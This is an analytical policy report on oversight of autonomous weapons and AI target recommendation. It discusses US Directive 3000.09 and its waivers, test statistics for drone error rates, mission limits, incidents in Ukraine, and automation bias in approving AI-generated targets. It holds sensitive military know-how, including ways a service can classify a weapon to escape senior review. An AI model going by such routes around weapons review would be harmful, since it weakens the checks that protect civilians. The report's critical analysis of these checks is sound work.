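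Any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. The defence act for fiscal 2026 now requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. The notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, but the department does not have to send another if it extends the waiver.

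### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that fell on 3 September 2026. As of early December there is no public sign of a new version, although the department could have issued one without announcing it. A law passed for fiscal 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. Anyone examining a US weapon should ask which version was in force when officials approved it.

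The memorandum also orders a review of the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual updates could help the rule keep up with AI, but they give each administration a regular chance to loosen it. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defines as allowing people to watch what a system does and correct it when necessary. If the revised directive applied this definition strictly, a drone that loses all contact at launch might not count as controllable.

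Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. In a 12 June letter, he asked Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm under the revised policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The offices that apply the directive have changed, even though no new text has been issued. In August 2025 the department moved its chief AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the memo ordering the move presented it as a way to drive AI adoption. Under the directive, the AI office monitors the AI in autonomous weapons and advises the Secretary on it, and the office now reports to one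 of the officials who approve those weapons for development.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with powers similar to those of a military service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. If the new command buys its own weapons, the directive will need to cover it too.

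### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain, Germany and Australia are parties. The United States is not, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

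Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. For a rifle, the answers rarely change after the first review. For the armoured-vehicle drone, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target depends on how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a tank, and in what surroundings. The reviewers therefore need test results, and their conclusions hold only for conditions similar to those in the tests.

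A one-time review works badly for software. If the manufacturer retrains the drone's recognition software, the drone looks the same but may make different mistakes. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to adapt weapons reviews to the kind of rapid change now familiar from the war in Ukraine. Article 36 refers to a "new weapon" without specifying how much change makes an old weapon new. The American rule is clearer on this point because it explicitly covers modifications.

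A weapon that keeps learning during operations is even harder to review, because no lawyer or tester has seen the version that carries out the attack. The simplest solution is to freeze the software before each mission and number every version. A legal opinion can then refer to a specific version, such as 4.2, and investigators can check whether that version was on the drone.

### What tests can and cannot show

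Under the directive, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will stay within its limits of time and area, rarely attack the wrong target, and work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but sets no maximum error rate, so someone has to decide what is acceptable.

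Suppose testers run 300 trial attacks with the armoured-vehicle drone and it never selects a wrong target. If the true error rate is *p* per attack and the trials are independent, the probability of 300 trials without an error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

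A drone that picks a wrong target once in 100 attacks would therefore get through all 300 trials without an error about one time in 20. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 1%. At that rate, an army that launched 2,000 drones could expect about 20 attacks on wrong targets.

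Stronger assurance requires many more trials. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. A single error in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Human crews also misidentify targets, so a limit of 1% need not disqualify a weapon. But officials should set the acceptable rate before they see the results.

The calculation also depends on where the trials took place. If 270 were in a desert and 30 in towns, the limit for towns is about 10%, because only the 30 urban trials count. If none took place in snow, the tests set no limit for snow. Repeated passes over the same parked tank in the same light are not independent, and 20 of them may provide little more information than one.

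An enemy will look for the conditions that cause mistakes, and a low average error rate offers little protection if the enemy can reproduce a rare failure at will. In his letter, Gallego raised the possibility of an adversary deliberately triggering an accident with a hastily fielded US weapon so that the country hosting US forces would restrict or end their access to its bases.

Simulation can supply far more trials than a test range, and the directive calls for it whenever feasible. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, recommended more repeated testing with digital twins, virtual copies of a weapon (GAO). The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations. But if a simulated drone never mistakes an ambulance for a tank, that is good evidence about the real drone only if the simulation reproduces whatever might confuse the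 real sensor. Testers need enough live trials to check that it does.

### When a software change should reopen the review

Under the directive, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the original approval. Smaller changes require tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive leaves "substantially" undefined, so the service that owns the weapon has considerable room to call a change minor. For the armoured-vehicle drone, a reasonable reading would be:

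| Change | Testing | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix the battery software | Confirm that safety features still work | No |
| Engineers retrain the recognition software on the same kinds of vehicle | Repeat the recognition trials | Only if its behaviour differs substantially |
| The army adds supply trucks to the target list | Test on military and civilian trucks | Yes |
| The army moves the drone from desert to towns | Test in towns | Yes, unless the first approval included towns |
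| The enemy starts using decoys | Test against the decoys | Yes, if nobody expected them and they substantially change the risk |

The last two changes happen without anyone altering the drone's software, so a review triggered only by new software versions would miss them. Monitoring therefore has to cover conditions on the battlefield as well as the weapon.

Retraining is the hardest case because, strictly, the 300 trials without an error are evidence only about the version tested. If engineers retrain the software every two weeks, repeating all 300 live trials each time may be impossible. A practical compromise is to run every new version through the same large set of recorded and simulated scenes, add a smaller number of live trials, and reopen the full review if the error rate rises above a limit set in advance. The testers should keep some scenes secret from the engineers, who might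 otherwise tune the software to pass.

### The British route

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (version 1.1, November 2024). Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. Each main part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for the risks of the AI used there. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, so it covers software that recommends targets as well as autonomous drones. The legal review under Article 36 is a separate requirement.

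The American system puts more weight on approval at two fixed points, by officials from different offices. This makes it harder for an enthusiastic service to push a weapon through by itself. But the officials who signed may have left by the time something goes wrong, and the directive assigns monitoring to the "owning Component", which is an organisation rather than a named person. British risk ownership continues while the system is in use, which makes it easier to find someone who must explain a failure. However, the British officer who owns the risk belongs to an organisation that may badly want the system, and may find it hard to refuse.

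A government could combine the two, with independent officials approving the weapon before fielding and one named officer owning the risk afterwards.

### How the review can miss a weapon

A service can avoid the senior review by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend, so a drone that can select its own targets may be exempt if the service declares that operators will always select them. The chair of the Geneva talks rejected this approach and judged a system only by its abilities. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval, but a change of procedure like the one possible with Anduril's Altius leaves few traces. An inspector should be suspicious if test reports show a weapon classified as semi-autonomous attacking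 targets that nobody selected, or if the exemption has no written record.

AI decision support usually falls outside the directive. The rules cover software inside a weapon that points out targets to its operator, but not a headquarters program that ranks targets for many different weapons, because that program is not a weapon. CSIS proposes treating the whole software chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Without such a change, a targeting program may enter service as an ordinary software purchase. If nobody can produce a legal review or a measured error rate for a program, it may have entered service this way.

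Congress has ordered the department to create a separate process for assessing its AI models, but this only partly fills the gap. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year. A targeting program that 40 analysts use could therefore go unassessed, no matter how many strikes it influences.

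Secrecy makes both problems harder to detect. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon of the relevant kind, or that the services had designed and categorized their weapons to stay exempt. The department has since disclosed little about how it applies the directive. It has good reason to hide the conditions in which a weapon fails, but publishing the number of reviews, refusals and waivers would give an enemy little help. If officials cite the review as a safeguard but will not confirm that any weapon has gone through it, the public cannot judge whether it works.

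### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat (POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*). The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and does not report to the services that buy them. For autonomous weapons, it also sets testing standards, sits on the directive's working group and directs retesting after changes.

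In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number was back up to 45 by September 2025. The order also ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year.

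The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post after the partial recovery, compared with 2.5 for each filled post before the cuts. Staff told auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which matters for drones that have to work under jamming.

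The office oversees especially few weapons on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Directive 3000.09 requires testing even for weapons that are not on the list, but the service may be the only one checking its own results for those weapons.

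GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify any that had. Evidence of such a case would be slow to appear, because an office with too few testers finds fewer faults.

The department is also short of AI specialists. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October audit in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), citing GAO findings from the same month, reports that the AI oversight office was 70% understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished. Officials conducting the senior review must verify that a weapon is consistent with that plan, which is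 difficult while so much of it is unfinished.

### The argument over faster approval

The department's leaders argue that slow approval also leads to deaths. Troops under drone attack need defences now, and an enemy may have changed tactics by the time a weapon completes a long review. Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A January 2026 memo on AI went further, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In his June memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warned that rivals were deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

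Hegseth's order to the test office also aimed to remove redundant work, and GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In November 2026 he issued guidance to shorten the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Critics reply that a weapon with hidden faults can endanger the troops it is supposed to protect. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging". Gallego warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict US access to its bases or airspace, which would hurt military operations far more than a delayed drone would.

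The argument for speed is strongest for defences against drones and missiles, but the directive already exempts many of these from senior review, and the waiver is available for other emergencies. Weakening the senior review would therefore mostly speed up approval of weapons that search for targets away from a defended position, where a mistake is more likely to kill civilians. It is also unclear whether the directive causes much delay. When the department rewrote it in 2023, advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new flowchart and working group would help developers, and that the text added no major new limits. The department could strengthen its case by publishing how long senior reviews take and how many weapons they have delayed.

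## Authorising a mission in which the weapon selects targets

Officials who approve a weapon for fielding cannot know where a commander will use it or who will be there, so the commander has to judge that before each mission. The crew of a piloted aircraft can still correct the commander's judgment when they arrive. With an autonomous weapon, the decision to launch may be the last that any person makes, so whoever makes it has to settle questions that a pilot would otherwise answer on the spot, such as which vehicle to hit and whether to wait for a bus to pass.

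Commanders can limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. They still do not know which vehicle it will choose, but these limits can make it much less likely to encounter vehicles it should not attack.

### What the order should contain

For example, before launching a drone that carries small missiles and attacks armoured vehicles in a marked area, the commander should decide seven things and record them.

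| Decision | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the drone may attack | Tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles, but nothing on wheels |
| Area | The boundary, and any excluded places inside it | Six square kilometres of farmland, without the village or the main road |
| Duration | Earliest and latest time of attack | 06:00 to 06:30 |
| Number of attacks | The maximum before someone must authorise the mission again | Two |
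| Expected civilian presence | An estimate, its source and its age | About 50 vehicles, from video of the same half-hour on the previous two days |
| Conditions for aborting | What would end the mission, and who is watching for it | A column of cars leaving the village, or friendly troops within a kilometre |
| Lost link | What the drone does if it loses contact | Stops attacking at once and flies back |

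Some of these limits are more dependable than others. The drone can keep to a time limit with its own clock, and ground crew can enforce the limit on attacks by loading only two missiles. The boundary works only if the drone knows where it is, and an enemy who jams radio links may jam satellite navigation as well. The conditions for aborting work only if someone can see the area and contact the drone. Without a link, checking the area just before launch becomes much more important.

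The rule on lost links needs particular care because, if the drone may continue attacking without contact, an enemy can end human supervision of the mission by jamming the link. The commander should allow attacks to continue without contact only if the mission would have been acceptable without a link from the start.

The order should also name the commander and the software version, and headquarters should keep a copy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave investigators without operator logs or video. The order cannot replace the missing video, but it records what the commander expected the drone to find.

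### What the commander needs to know

A commander who authorises such a mission needs to know the conditions in which the recognition software fails, but does not need to understand neural networks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance can drop quickly in surroundings that differ from the training data, even if the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. In one of its examples, a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Engineers can also make a well-trained model perform worse elsewhere by tuning it too closely to the place where they test it.

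The commander needs results from tests done before fielding in similar terrain, light and weather, a list of objects that the software tends to confuse with targets, and the date of its last update. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition models need continuous updates with real battlefield data as enemies get better at evading them. It also reports that the recognition range in combat averages one kilometre and reaches up to two in the best conditions. A drone near the boundary of its mission area could therefore spot vehicles well outside that area, and the commander should know whether the drone would chase them.

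To make this decision, the commander needs to know, besides the error rate per attack, how often the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle it sees for a target and roughly how many real targets are in the area. Suppose the drone mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for targets, recognises 90% of tanks, and has enough missiles to attack everything it identifies as a target. Among 200 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks, it would make about 18 correct attacks and one wrong one. With only two tanks, it would make about two correct attacks and one wrong one. If the tanks had left, every attack would be wrong. A weapon that did well in tests can therefore get poor results when a commander launches it on weak evidence that targets are present.

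### How limits change the risk

Suppose the staff's first draft of the order covered a full hour and included the main road, where they expected 200 civilian vehicles. The drone has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a target. The expected number of wrong attacks is:

200 × 0.005 = 1

The chance of at least one wrong attack is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The order in the table leaves out the main road and halves the time, which cuts the expected traffic to 50 vehicles. The expected number of wrong attacks falls to 0.25, and the chance of at least one falls to about 22%. To bring that chance below 5%, the commander would have to cut the expected traffic to about ten vehicles.

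The staff reduced the risk more by leaving the main road out of the area than they would have by halving the stretch inside it, because the same cars would still have driven through the remaining half. Tighter limits also make the drone less likely to find tanks, so the commander has to judge whether the likely military gain still justifies a 22% risk.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

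- **The error rate.** As with the 300 trial attacks before fielding, a perfect result on 300 civilian vehicles would not rule out a true rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be 87% under the first draft and 39% under the final order.
- **The traffic.** If an evacuation brought 1,000 vehicles into the area, the expected number of wrong attacks would be five.
- **One look at each vehicle.** A circling drone may examine the same car many times. If it looked at each of the 50 vehicles five times, and each look carried a separate 0.5% risk, the chance of a wrong attack would rise from 22% to 71%.
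- **Enough missiles.** The expected numbers assume that the drone can attack every vehicle it misidentifies. With two missiles it can make at most two wrong attacks, but the chance of at least one stays about the same.

The formula also treats errors as independent, like separate coin tosses. Software errors often have a common cause, however. Low sun or a popular model of van could confuse the drone again and again, along with every other drone that runs the same version. Suppose that on one mission in 20 the conditions cause the drone to mistake 10% of civilian vehicles for targets, and that on the other 19 it makes no mistakes. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but the risk looks very different:

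| With no limit on attacks | 200 vehicles | 50 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per mission | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one if errors are independent | 63% | 22% |
| Chance of at least one if errors share a cause | 5% | 5% |
| Average wrong attacks on a bad mission if errors share a cause | 20 | 5 |

When errors share a cause, most missions go well and a few go terribly. Cutting the traffic still reduces the number of victims, but it no longer makes a bad mission noticeably less likely. The limit on attacks becomes the most valuable protection, because a drone with two missiles cannot make 20 mistakes. But an army that launched ten such drones together would lose much of that protection. Past success is also less reassuring, because the army would have about a 36% chance of flying 20 missions without an error and might then conclude that the drone was safe.

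### Which decisions should go higher

Local commanders usually know the area best and can act before a target moves, so they should be able to authorise routine missions within limits that their superiors have already set. A higher headquarters should decide whether to:

- use the weapon without a link where civilians are likely to be present;
- use it in conditions that differ from those in its tests;
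- try a new weapon or a new autonomous mode in combat for the first time;
- allow further missions once the total risk in an area reaches a set level.

The total matters because small risks add up. Four missions that each encounter 50 civilian vehicles put 200 at risk, which brings the chance of at least one wrong attack back to 63%. If four commanders each authorised one mission, each would have accepted a 22% risk, and perhaps none would have known the total. Only a headquarters that sees all four orders can limit the total.

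Ministers should decide whether a weapon may search for people and attack them without supervision. The Red Cross and campaigners object to such weapons, so a government that permits them is making a political choice and should have to defend it to the legislature.

### The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a combat test that apparently took place around mid-2024. He was speaking to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line near the contested town of Chasiv Yar and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software searched a set area for targets and attacked them. Nobody was connected to the drones or could see their video,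 and, in his words, "everything it sees will be killed". After piloted drones inspected the area, the victims were judged to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The source of the account is named and in a position to know, but also sells drones. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv has not confirmed the account. The deaths are inferred from the later inspection, and other weapons could have killed soldiers in such a heavily contested place. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. It also cites a Ukrainian commander who said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

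Very little is public about the authorisation, and press accounts do not state who approved the test or whether any minister knew. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans its drones from fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, although officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the ban already applied in 2024, either someone had the power to grant an exception or the test broke the ban.

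The accounts mention an area and a number of drones, but no time limit and no estimate of how many civilians might be present. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones had almost no limit on target type. If so, anyone in the area who was not a Russian soldier would have been in danger too, such as a Ukrainian patrol or a resident who had stayed behind.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

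A Russian drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on the afternoon of 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The regional governor reported nine people injured, including an eight-year-old boy, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*.

The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been working autonomously. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this drone and others of the same type, the Molniya. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so investigators could view stored images of the terrain, as well as code that they said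 showed which kinds of target the software could recognise.

Five days before the strike, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister described a find that fits this account, a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія* (2026) reported the find at the time.

Most of the evidence still comes from one side in the war. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia identified the computers from the newspaper's photographs, but the photographs showed modules from two other drones. The article does not show wreckage of the fatal drone. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Kateryna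 Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The deaths are beyond doubt and the case for autonomy is strong, but nobody outside Russia appears to know who authorised the mission or what they considered.

Investigators can reconstruct part of the decision. They believe operators sent the drone to a particular gas station and left it to select the final target, apparently propane tanks. On the way in, it failed to clear a nearby building and exploded. The deaths therefore seem to have resulted from a navigation failure rather than an error in recognising the target.

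Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. That is true, but they also chose a gas station in the middle of a city, where any honest estimate of civilian presence would have included customers and staff. An accurate hit on the propane tanks might have killed more people than the crash did. A lawyer using the US definitions could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous, because people had selected a specific group of targets, the tanks at one gas station.

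Autonomy still made a difference, because a pilot with live video could have seen the building or the people and steered the drone away. With nobody watching, the commander has to consider everything the drone might hit on its way to the target, as well as the target itself.

### The argument from jamming and speed

Armies have good reasons to want weapons that work unsupervised. Jamming can cut off an operator just as the drone approaches its target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that AI-powered drones can remove the need to communicate with operators, but take more money and long testing to develop. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. One operator also cannot check 50 drones that all find targets within a few seconds.

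Supporters also argue that these weapons would spare soldiers from combat. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, wants robots and drones to carry out combat operations whenever possible to save soldiers' lives. He has also said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, those tests have caused no reported deaths.

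These arguments support letting a drone steer itself much better than they support letting it choose its target. The CSIS figure is about navigation, and a drone can navigate by itself to a target that a person has chosen. Meduza notes that, until recently, machine vision was used on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target the operator had already picked. Locking on this way can overcome jamming over the last kilometre or so while a person still chooses the target. Jamming justifies letting the weapon choose the target only if the link is likely to fail before anyone can see it.

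The argument from speed is strong for air defence weapons such as the Phalanx gun. It is weaker for an attack on tanks parked under trees, where a commander can often take a few minutes to look again. Even if nobody can supervise a mission, the commander may be able to use a different weapon or wait.

### Where limits set in advance stop working

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a person can exercise judgment before launch instead of throughout the mission. They are sometimes right. If a commander sends a drone to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea for 30 minutes, a supervisor may have nothing useful to decide. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, but argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that they cannot replace people in close ground combat. A child crouching by a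 road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and limits on the mission's area or duration would not help a drone tell which.

Target types have the same weakness. If a tank's crew climb out and surrender, the drone may still identify the tank as a target. The commander could not have included the surrender in the order because it had not happened yet.

Ramos's own experience complicates the case for human control because it shows that people with plenty of information can make terrible mistakes. In 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. But a panicked radio call soon alerted Ramos, who immediately took responsibility. Nobody could have reached a drone without a communications link, and if a software flaw had caused its mistake, the drone might have repeated it at the next vehicle.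 Supervision is valuable partly because it can prevent a second wrong attack.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and calls human control an illusion once jamming has cut off the drones, because nobody can verify what they saw or attacked, even afterwards. That claim is too sweeping for the mission at sea, where the commander can know almost everything that matters in advance, but much more convincing for a town near the front, where residents come and go.

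A commander can check a mission's limits by comparing how long the information stays reliable with how long the drone will fly. If the staff can predict traffic for only 20 minutes, an order that lasts an hour leaves 40 minutes in which nobody has judged the risk to civilians. The commander should also find out what happened on each mission before approving the next, for example by sending a piloted drone to look, as the Ukrainians reportedly did near Chasiv Yar.

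Far behind enemy lines, both the inspection and the first estimate may be impossible. Jamming makes the case for autonomy strongest there, but the commander often knows least about who is present. Without recent satellite or aerial reconnaissance images, the commander has no sound basis for setting an area or a time limit, and should use the drone only against a fixed target that someone has already identified.

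## Making human approval of recommended targets real

AI decision support may identify targets for a commander by searching video, intercepted calls and other intelligence. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes as a mix of computer vision, machine learning and data integration. Israel used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. These programs usually do not go through the senior review for autonomous weapons, so the main safeguard against a bad recommendation is the person who approves it. That person may have full authority to reject a target but no practical way to tell that the recommendation is wrong.

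### From data to strike

Suppose software recommends a warehouse as a rocket store, because trucks visit it at night and a phone linked to a rocket unit has been nearby. Several people handle the recommendation before anyone attacks. The steps vary between armed forces, but a typical sequence might be:

| Stage | What people see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the search | Engineers and intelligence staff see the data sources and test results | What counts as a sign of a rocket store, and how high a score a building needs to reach the list |
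| Recommendation | An analyst sees a ranked list with the warehouse near the top | Which entries to examine, and in what order |
| Checking | The analyst sees the video, calls and maps that the system links to the entry | Whether to order new images, find another source or drop the target |
| Planning | Planners see a suggested weapon and an estimate of civilian harm | The weapon, the time and the direction of attack |
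| Legal advice | A lawyer sees the target file | Whether to advise against the strike or ask for more evidence |
| Approval | The commander sees a summary, perhaps with a score | Whether to approve, reject or delay |
| Strike | The crew may see live video for a few minutes | Whether to call off the attack |

The commander has the most authority in this sequence but may see less of the evidence than anyone else. If the phone was last near the warehouse three weeks ago, the commander will know that only if someone kept the date in the summary.

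People make some of the most important choices before there is any target to approve. If a system scores 1,000 buildings above 0.9 and 3,000 above 0.7, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 2,000 weaker cases to the list. A commander looking at one warehouse may not know that anyone lowered the threshold. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a person placed only at the end of such a process provides the appearance of control, and that attention to this last step draws scrutiny away from how people prepared the data. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly argues that the software shapes the decision before the person making it gets involved.

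Mimran, an Israeli expert on law and military technology who has taken part in targeting deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that when a system locates a target, a team rather than a single officer weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of the attack. Commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations. But a team can add little if all its members work from the same summary. After the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, much of the public debate was about whether AI had misidentified the building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers that question too narrow because the software is only one part of the targeting process.

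### Why approval can become a formality

The Cove published a scenario in which an Australian commander receives a target recommendation at 2:47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to decide. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds. An allied country supplied the software, and an allied intelligence team the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying activity around the target. The commander can ask one or two questions but cannot repeat 16 hours of work, so the commander is really deciding whether to trust the people and software that did it. Within the same 90 seconds, the commander also has to ask whether Australian or allied rules apply.

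The screen in this scenario shows a confidence score of 0.94. If the score is accurate, about 60 of every 1,000 targets with that score are wrong. The score may also be incomplete. For example, it may cover whether a building stores rockets but not whether families are sheltering next door. Scores become less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that operators cannot consistently spot these failures in real time.

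The approver also often can't see what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a system that presents a single "best" target after filtering out competing explanations. If the warehouse might equally be a food depot that receives deliveries at night, and the file doesn't mention this, the commander has nothing to weigh against the recommendation. Language models may make the problem worse because, as Küsters and Conradie (2026) point out in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, they present wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones.

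Quotas also put pressure on officers to approve targets. If a headquarters expects 100 approved targets a day, officers have to replace any target they reject but may never hear again about a doubtful one they approve. Küsters and Conradie blame weak oversight more on incentives like these than on the technology. They write that in both the United States and Israel, a person formally approves every AI-generated target, but the surrounding system makes genuine control unlikely.

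Automation bias can then lead people to accept the system's recommendations. Bode notes that people defer to machines more readily under the stress typical of war. Official procedure can have the same effect even when the individual isn't biased. In 2003 the US Patriot missile system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to the system misidentifying aircraft and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

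Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, concludes that the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice, because often the only difference is a person who is likely to show automation bias. Whether that is right depends on how often people defer to the system's recommendations, which researchers have tested several times.

### What the experiments found

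Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments in 2022, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published it in a journal in 2024. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most test rounds, they then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

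People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to increase reliance on it, though the differences are modest. Switching also includes taking good advice, so these figures don't show how often AI misled people.

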